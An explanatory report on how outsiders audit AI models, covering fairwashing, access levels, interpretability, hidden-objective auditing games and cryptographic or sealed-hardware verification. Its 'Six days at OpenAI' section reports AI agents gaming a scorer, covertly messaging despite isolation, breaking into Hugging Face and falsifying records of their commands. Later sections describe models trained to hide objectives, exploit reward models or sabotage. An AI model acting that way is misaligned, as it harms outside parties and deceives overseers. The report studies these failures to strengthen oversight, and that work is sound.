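One defense is to include applications whose outcomes the auditor already knows. If the bank's answers are wrong more often than a competent model's would be, the auditor has reason to be suspicious. But a clever bank will change its answers only in borderline cases. If a rejected woman had a 50% chance of repaying, approving her is as likely to correct a mistake as to make one, so the error rate barely changes.

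Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this defense fails if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. As long as some set of answers would look both fair and competent, the company can find it and submit it. The auditor therefore shouldn't rely on public datasets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Keeping a test set secret is difficult when every query goes to the developer's own computers.

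A private dataset helps an auditor detect cheating, but not always enough. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of models that predict employment from US census data and models that recognize traits in photos of celebrities. The simulated cheats applied standard methods for making a model fairer, but only to the answers the auditor saw. They could conceal fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set a detection threshold and increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000. The gap a cheat could hide shrank to zero when the model's task was to recognize smiling, but in the other three cases a cheat could still hide some of the gap at 5,000 queries. Recognizing a smile is easy, so competent models all reach about the same accuracy and altered answers stand out. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, which makes altered answers harder to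 tell from ordinary errors.

Auditors can also compare the answers from a company's official audit interface with an independent stream of its real decisions, as Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues propose in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). The two don't have to match exactly, because the method estimates how often they should agree. The bank's auditor could collect decision letters from customers and check whether the model the bank provided would have made the same decisions. But companies can adapt too, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes their contest with auditors as an arms race.

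After a chatbot's release, an auditor could make a similar check by sending the same prompts through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers. The auditor would need to repeat each prompt many times, because answers to the same prompt vary. Before release, there are no customer accounts and so no second source to compare against, even though an audit could do the most to prevent harm then.

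### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows how much access outside researchers may get in practice. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat the scoring program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

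Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had six days over three visits to investigate at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and anything that happened after 13 July, although the agents later compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

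The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. Outsiders therefore couldn't rerun the events with one condition changed, for instance to see whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

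In other respects, the access was generous. METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. It took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The data also improved between visits. At first, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

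To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any auditor who depends on records chosen by the company could use a similar check.

The agents had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out better-hidden ones.

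Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for the three investigators to read. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. A bigger computing budget let the investigators cover far more material, but they had to rely on a model whose work they couldn't fully check.

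Goyal and colleagues cite the case as an example of how little authority auditors have, and call it the only external investigation. The second claim is a bit too strong, since OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent and stands by its conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. OpenAI had let METR in voluntarily. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 didn't even require the incident to be reported, because it defines a critical safety incident so narrowly.

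### Standard levels of access

Auditors currently negotiate access, data and computing case by case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says only that outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to match these standards, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

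| | AL1 (best practice) | AL2 (state of the art) | AL3 (more innovative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, and the option to switch filters off | Output probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | All internal values and gradients, fine-tuning toward any objective, direct access to the filters |
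| Information | System prompt, general facts about the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, statements about the company's own tests | How the company ran its tests, settings for tools and data access | Full test reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

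AL1 counts as black-box access, but it offers much more than a customer gets. For measuring dangerous capabilities, a version of the model that doesn't refuse may well be more useful than access to the hidden layers. Authors also apply the labels differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box.

The companies haven't always met even the lowest level. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within the companies' reach. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box methods on a closed model, but they worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. Companies could reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors study a model's internals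 through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

METR's investigation doesn't fit any of the three levels. The transcripts were the sort of material that belongs in AL3, but the investigators had less than a third of the minimum time and couldn't use the main model. The levels also don't include a computing budget, and without its free credits METR could have analyzed only a small part of what OpenAI gave it.

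An auditor with all of AL3 could still fail to reach a useful conclusion. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have committed to giving outsiders access. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating an evaluation like any other experiment and asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, METR's transcripts are good evidence that the agents coordinated an attack, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's next model would do the same.

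Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra writes that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about this risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. By contrast, the bank's auditor could work from outputs alone because the bank's claim defined exactly what to count.

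## Examining how a model works inside

An auditor who counts outputs learns what a model did on the sampled cases. An auditor who can also see how the model reaches its answers can predict what it will do on untested cases, and may find a problem nobody thought to test for. Some models are short enough to print on an index card, but with a large language model, researchers can follow only part of what happens on a single prompt.

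### Models an auditor can simply read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints a complete model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It gives one point for being 18 to 24 at release, one for a past arrest under a local ordinance, and one for passing each of two thresholds on the number of past arrests. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95.3%.

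A learning program chose the items and points from data, but an auditor can check the result by hand because there are at most 18 combinations. The auditor would soon notice that a person with no past arrests has a predicted risk of 50% at age 24 and 26.9% at 25. Testing the model on a sample would reveal that drop only if the sample contained enough such people and somebody compared those two ages.

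Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explained black boxes. The explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the two models always agreed, the simpler one could replace the black box. If they agree in only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%.

An imitation can also match the original model's outputs but calculate them differently. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a risk tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. An auditor who sees only the outputs can report that scores differ by race, but can't conclude from this that the model uses race to calculate them.

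The recidivism prediction tool COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If each input has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. An auditor could see that the first rule uses sex and challenge it without running any tests.

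Rudin calls it a myth that readable models lose accuracy on data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, and reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%. But Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that readable models can take much more expert work to build. The argument for readable models is therefore strong for loan and bail decisions, but weaker for scans and driving. Rudin suggests that companies selling black boxes for high-stakes decisions might have to report the accuracy of a readable alternative. An auditor could check that figure by building such a model.

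### A small network taken apart

Nobody writes the rules inside a neural network, so researchers have to infer them from its weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues made one of the most complete attempts in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, the correct answer for 100 and 20 is 7.

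The network learned to do this with circles. It first places each number *a* at the angle *wa* on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then uses the trigonometric identities taught in school to get from the angles of *a* and *b* to the angle of their sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

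A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. The network adds up the scores from five values of *k*. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, which helps bring its total well below the correct answer's.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's calculation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

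"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes its network's algorithm as "fully" reverse-engineered. Here, "fully" means that the researchers can name the method, find each step in the weights and predict the effect of deleting a component, but not that they have accounted for every parameter. Their formula explains 95% of the variation in the output scores, and most but not all of the neurons fit the pattern. Because an auditor could have tested all 12,769 possible inputs, the analysis adds little assurance that the answers are right, but it does show how the network gets them.

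Another network trained on the same task may work differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later research that found a second algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and networks that run several algorithms in parallel. After a developer retrains a model, an auditor would have to check whether the old explanation still holds.

### Sparse autoencoders

For modular addition, the researchers knew what kind of mathematics to look for. There is no such guide for language models, and a single neuron in them often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because the models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

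A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity at one layer, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each token. Call this list *x*. The autoencoder converts *x* into a list *z*, usually much longer, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In a common version, which the primer in *Position* (2025) sets out, training minimizes

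‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy. The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly and give it a label, such as "AI regulation". They call these entries *features*.

To measure how much the features capture, researchers can replace the original activity in the language model with the autoencoder's copy. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 if zeros replace the activity, and is 2.8 with the copy. The autoencoder has then recovered 90% of the loss. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that a significant part of what the copy misses, called "dark matter", consists of regular features that the autoencoder never learned. Even a score of 99% would be weak evidence that the features capture a behavior that appears in one conversation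 in a million, because such a rare behavior hardly affects the average.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) to reconstruct the steps between a prompt and an answer. The method is meant to show how one active feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't show.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's layers that process each token. It uses sparse features in place of neurons. They run one prompt through it, copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, so that the output matches exactly. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The resulting graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. With the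 default settings, this reduces the number of nodes by about a factor of ten and the explained share of behavior by about 20%. The researchers group and label the remaining nodes. Because the graph describes the replacement, they then change the same features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a shortcut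 straight from Dallas to Austin.

Most of the computing goes into training the replacement model, which researchers can then reuse for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger job uses less than a thousandth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. People's time may be a tighter limit than computing, since even a pruned graph takes considerable effort to interpret.

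How much of a model's behavior the method explains depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the replacement, without corrections, chose the same next token as a small research model | 50% of test prompts |
| Influence on the answer traced back to the prompt through features, in one representative graph | 61% |
| Error in the replacement's copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity | 22% |
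| Prompts on which the researchers gained satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter |

Some of the failures would matter to an auditor. In one, the researchers told the model to write malware, disguising the instruction with scrambled capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The method also takes the attention patterns as given. When the model was asked in a multiple-choice question when World War II ended, it answered "B". The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had picked out 1945. Feature labels can also mislead, since a feature labeled "US cities" may leave out New York and Los Angeles because narrower features represent those cities instead.

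The tools have since become easier to get. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library that its developers tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. Some specialists have lowered their ambitions. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, says his team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems where it can test whether a method helps (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

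### A game with a hidden objective

A good test of these methods is whether they help an auditor find a deliberately hidden problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a secret objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model.

The objective relied on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. A *reward model* scores the chatbot's answers during training, and it may score some answers higher than they deserve. The researchers taught their model about a list of such errors and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited listed errors that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. One symptom was that it recommended bottled water too often.

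The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behavior.

The result favors deep access, but it comes from one model and only one team lacked that access, so differences in skill could account for some of it. All the winning teams had both the weights and the data, so the result also doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone. This matters because a company might let an auditor inspect a model's internals but refuse to share the training data.

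### Automated auditors

Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by having an AI agent play such a game repeatedly, starting from scratch each time. A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave an agent the same hidden-objective model, along with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. But the researchers had used this auditing game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

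A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had different results. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly opposing AI regulation, and further training not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

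| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Needs the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from varied prompts written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with the same kind of helper | No | 53.2% |
| Researchers shift the model's internal values toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, though they were occasionally decisive. With one type, the agent never discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation through conversation alone. A list of the model's most active features included "AI governance and oversight", which led the agent to ask about the subject and confirm the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. It used a good tool only five or ten times before going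 back to chatting, or followed false leads.

Models were easier to audit when the researchers had implanted the behavior using documents that described it rather than example conversations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of the document-trained models, but on the hardest conversation-trained models most of the advantage over plain chat disappeared. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned frontier model would resemble.

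Later methods have done better with access to the weights. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small trained component that makes a model report its learned behaviors, and reaches 59% across the 56 models. The next-best method in its comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported a best figure of 58%, so the lead may be small. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improves the honesty technique and finds 83% to 91% of behaviors in the document-trained models. The best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87% on the same models.

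Some of the failures may come from the benchmark itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models. Only seven showed their supposed behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than an unmodified model. The paper's method, which fine-tunes a limited number of parameters, worked on all seven.

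The AuditBench score also doesn't penalize false accusations, since every model in it has a hidden behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. An Anthropic researcher then read the agent's reports and a selection of the conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

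On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarized thousands of transcripts. The audit didn't examine the models' internals, and the sabotage was open enough to detect by reading the right transcripts.

### Probes and model size

Larger models are harder to reverse-engineer, but some of their properties can be easier to detect. Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) found that linear probes become more accurate as models get larger. A linear probe detects one property, such as whether a statement is false, by taking a weighted sum of a model's internal values, with weights learned from labeled examples. Because the probe doesn't have to explain the rest of the model, it can become more accurate if a larger model separates true statements from false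 ones more cleanly, even though the complete circuit is harder to trace.

An auditor has to know what to look for and have examples of it. Accuracy on familiar examples may not extend to new ones. Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie-detecting probes, for example, did much worse on new kinds of lies.

### Claims that internal evidence can support

An auditor can read a points-based score or a short rule list and state exactly which inputs the model uses, how much each one counts and what the model will do in every possible case. The auditor can also confirm or refute the claim "This model doesn't use race" by reading the model, although another input may still stand in for race.

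An auditor of a small reverse-engineered network can state which method the network uses and predict how it will respond when its parts change. Researchers have turned a few such explanations into proofs of the network's accuracy. Each explanation or proof applies to one trained network, on a task simple enough that someone has worked out the algorithm.

For a large language model, internal evidence can support a claim about one answer, such as "the model got to Austin by way of Texas", if changing the relevant internal features changes the answer as predicted. A probe can support a claim about one property, on the kinds of text where someone has tested the probe. Internal evidence can also lead an auditor to a hidden behavior, which the auditor can then confirm with ordinary prompts.

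Examining a model's internals can't yet support the claim that a frontier model has no hidden objective. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is hiding something, and uses a method that finds 59% of hidden behaviors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the suspicion should fall only to about 4%. Even that drop assumes that a real hidden objective would be as easy to find as the ones researchers have planted.

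## Auditing a model without handing it over

A bank can lend its auditor a copy of its loan model under a contract. Frontier developers rarely share their models this way, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model for free or train away its refusals. The auditor therefore has to test the model on the developer's computers, and can't easily tell whether it is the one customers use.

In cryptographic approaches, the developer first makes a *commitment* by publishing a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes but can't be used to recover the weights. A developer that later swaps the model can't make the new weights match the old hash. The auditor still needs evidence that a particular answer came from the committed weights.

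### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Unlike formal verification, it covers only the inputs that were actually run. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in an audit with four steps:

1. The company publishes commitments to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights.
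2. The auditor sends a program to run on them, such as "score these applications and report the approval rates".
3. The company runs the program privately and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof, which takes about 10 milliseconds.

To make the proof, the company writes the calculation as a grid of whole numbers with rules connecting the cells. For a ReLU unit, the rule is that its input and output must appear together in a fixed table. The software turns the grid and its rules into polynomials that are identical only if every rule holds. The company has to commit to these polynomials before it learns the point where they will be compared, which is drawn at random from *q* possibilities. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation passes with a probability of at most *d*/*q*.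 With *d* at one million and *q* at 2¹²⁴, that is about 5 × 10⁻³².

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried this on a film recommender with about a million parameters, to check whether it ranked a film lower than it should, which would suggest censorship. Estimating the film's rank to within five percentage points took 600 queries and cost $0.42. Getting within one point took 14,979 queries and cost $10.59. Proofs of training cost far more. An audit that compared two training runs of the recommender cost $8,456. The method hides the model's weights but reveals its architecture.

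This kind of audit is also feasible for other narrow models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints while keeping both the tree and the data secret.

### What 3,000 proved queries would cost

Proofs take longer to generate for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof covering 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 it tested and 526 seconds for the largest, which has about six times as many parameters. *DiFR* (2025) puts the proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model at 803 seconds per pass through the network, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer proved one token at a time. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs for models with tens of billions of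 parameters computationally prohibitive.

By November 2026, these proofs were practical for short texts. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of inference by Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype built with academic and industry partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Maverick appears to be the largest model with detailed proving figures. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework "capable of supporting" the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3, which is a weaker claim than having proved the whole model.

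The table scales the published figures up to 3,000 queries. The FlashProve row assumes that the GPU costs $3 an hour.

| Model | Each query | Cost per query | Cost of 3,000 | Time on one machine | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender, 2024 | One prediction | 0.07 cents | $2.10 | 1.6 hours | Yes |
| Small image classifier, 2024 | One image | 11 cents | $320 | 250 hours | Yes |
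| Qwen2.5-32B with Sable, 2026 | 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents | $192 | 77 hours | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick with FlashProve, 2026 | 1,024 tokens | 0.8 cents | $23 | 8 hours | Yes |

After two years of improvements in software and hardware, proving that a large language model produced a page of text costs less than proving one answer from a small image classifier did in 2024. If proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used for each token, proofs for 3,000 short queries to a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token would take about 240 hours and cost about $720, which a regulator could afford.

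The table leaves out some preparation and checking. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, which it does once. Checking a proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so an auditor would need roughly 17 hours of processor time to check 3,000 proofs. Storing those proofs would take about 56 gigabytes.

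FlashProve and Sable also differ in how much of a reply they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the given text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay. An optional setting covers every token of a reply under a looser test. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the decision to stop, but each proof reveals something about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable in its current form only for open-weight models.

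Proving long agent runs is still impractical. Some of AISI's hacking tests need 10 million tokens or more per attempt. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so 10 million would take about 25 hours, and its published figures are for windows of only 1,024 tokens. Sable handled 16,384 tokens at once but ran out of GPU memory on a test with twice as many.

### Proving that customers get the tested model

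Proofs can also show that the model in use is the one that was audited. A company could attach a proof to every reply, but Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times. Proving replies only when they are occasionally challenged takes less computation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposes this approach for checking served answers against the weights that were evaluated.

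Suppose an auditor collects replies through ordinary customer accounts, picks 299 at random and asks the company to prove that each came from the committed model. The company must not know in advance which replies the auditor will pick. If it had used another model for 1% of replies, it would have less than a 5% chance of escaping detection. At Sable's price, the proofs would cost about $19.

The harder requirement is that customers get a version of the model that the company can prove things about. Commercial servers use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles together. A proof needs one exact answer, so Sable and FlashProve both convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, while FlashProve's version of Maverick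 differs from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. If customers get the floating-point original, the proof covers a similar but not identical model. If they get the whole-number version, every request takes longer, whether or not anyone asks for a proof. In Solberg's tests, that version took roughly 75% longer to run than a fast standard setup.

Checking part of a calculation can be much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals those along a few random paths through the network. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. But one check can miss a false answer, and each check reveals some of the weights.

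A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover the filters around a model or the hidden instructions it receives, unless the company commits to those too. It can't reveal a second model that the company uses internally and never committed to. Still, FAR.AI's account of the *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful, partly because developers want protection against tampering by their own staff.

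### Sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what runs there. The hardware uses a secret key built in by its maker to sign a statement, called an attestation, that lists hashes of the software it has loaded. Anyone can check the signature.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes an audit designed around this hardware. The developer sends encrypted weights to the sealed area, and the auditor sends encrypted questions and grading code. Each first checks the attestation to confirm that the right software is running. The software then runs the test, releases a single overall result and publishes a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. Later, the developer serves customers from another sealed area,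 which stops if the weights don't match the audited hash. Every reply carries its own attestation, so a customer can confirm that it came from the audited model.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight chatbot, on ordinary processors. It ran at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without sealing. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of that ratio came from using ordinary processors, which cost $2.61 even without sealing. At these rates, 3,000 queries of 1,024 tokens would take 19 days and cost about $180. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, which would lower the cost to about $18.

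Sealing doesn't require a separate mathematical argument for every operation, as a cryptographic proof does, so the main limit on model size is memory. The researchers had to compress Llama to four bits per parameter, and it answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version (which also had a different context size). The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that sealing on Nvidia's H100 didn't yet extend across several GPUs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar technology for protecting customers' data and its own weights, so frontier developers have their own reasons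 to work on this.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, which for the prototype was Amazon. If the maker's key leaks or the seal has a flaw, someone could sign a false audit result. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on sealed hardware, including some that read secrets through side effects of a calculation and others that misuse the computer's memory. They suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights and the test.

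*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only cryptography and to be able to recheck the evidence later. It recommends sealed hardware when they are willing to trust the hardware's maker.

### Supervised access

An auditor can also work at the developer's offices, as METR did at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors and potential buyers. They propose having an AI summarize material that is too sensitive to show to any outsider. Auditors working off site could use a restricted interface instead.

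Model size adds little to the overhead, because the model runs on the developer's own machines at normal speed. The auditor can follow up a strange answer, fine-tune the model if the developer agrees, or run a hacking test with millions of tokens.

But the auditor has to take the developer's word for which weights are behind the interface. A company could connect a safer model, leave records out of a search or provide an AI summary that omits something important, and a nondisclosure agreement would not prevent this. Commitments could help here too. If the company published a hash of the weights before the visit, the auditor could later ask for proofs that randomly selected answers came from those weights. This would work only for short answers and a version of the model that supports proofs.

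### Keeping the test secret too

These arrangements mostly protect the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in 2025 that outside evaluation can't be effective unless it protects the secrets of both sides, and that existing methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluator's. A developer that has seen the evaluator's questions can train its next model on them, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how that model handles new questions.

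In the zero-knowledge audit described above, the company runs the auditor's program, so it sees every question. The auditor can hold the questions back until the company has committed to its weights, which prevents the company from training that version on them. But the auditor needs new questions for the next audit. Supervised access has the same problem.

Sealed hardware can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, but the auditor sees less detail. Schnabl's design releases only one overall result, which also makes it harder for an auditor's program to leak the weights. A sealed audit that released only an average could have missed two of the three sabotaging models that an Anthropic researcher caught by reading individual conversations.

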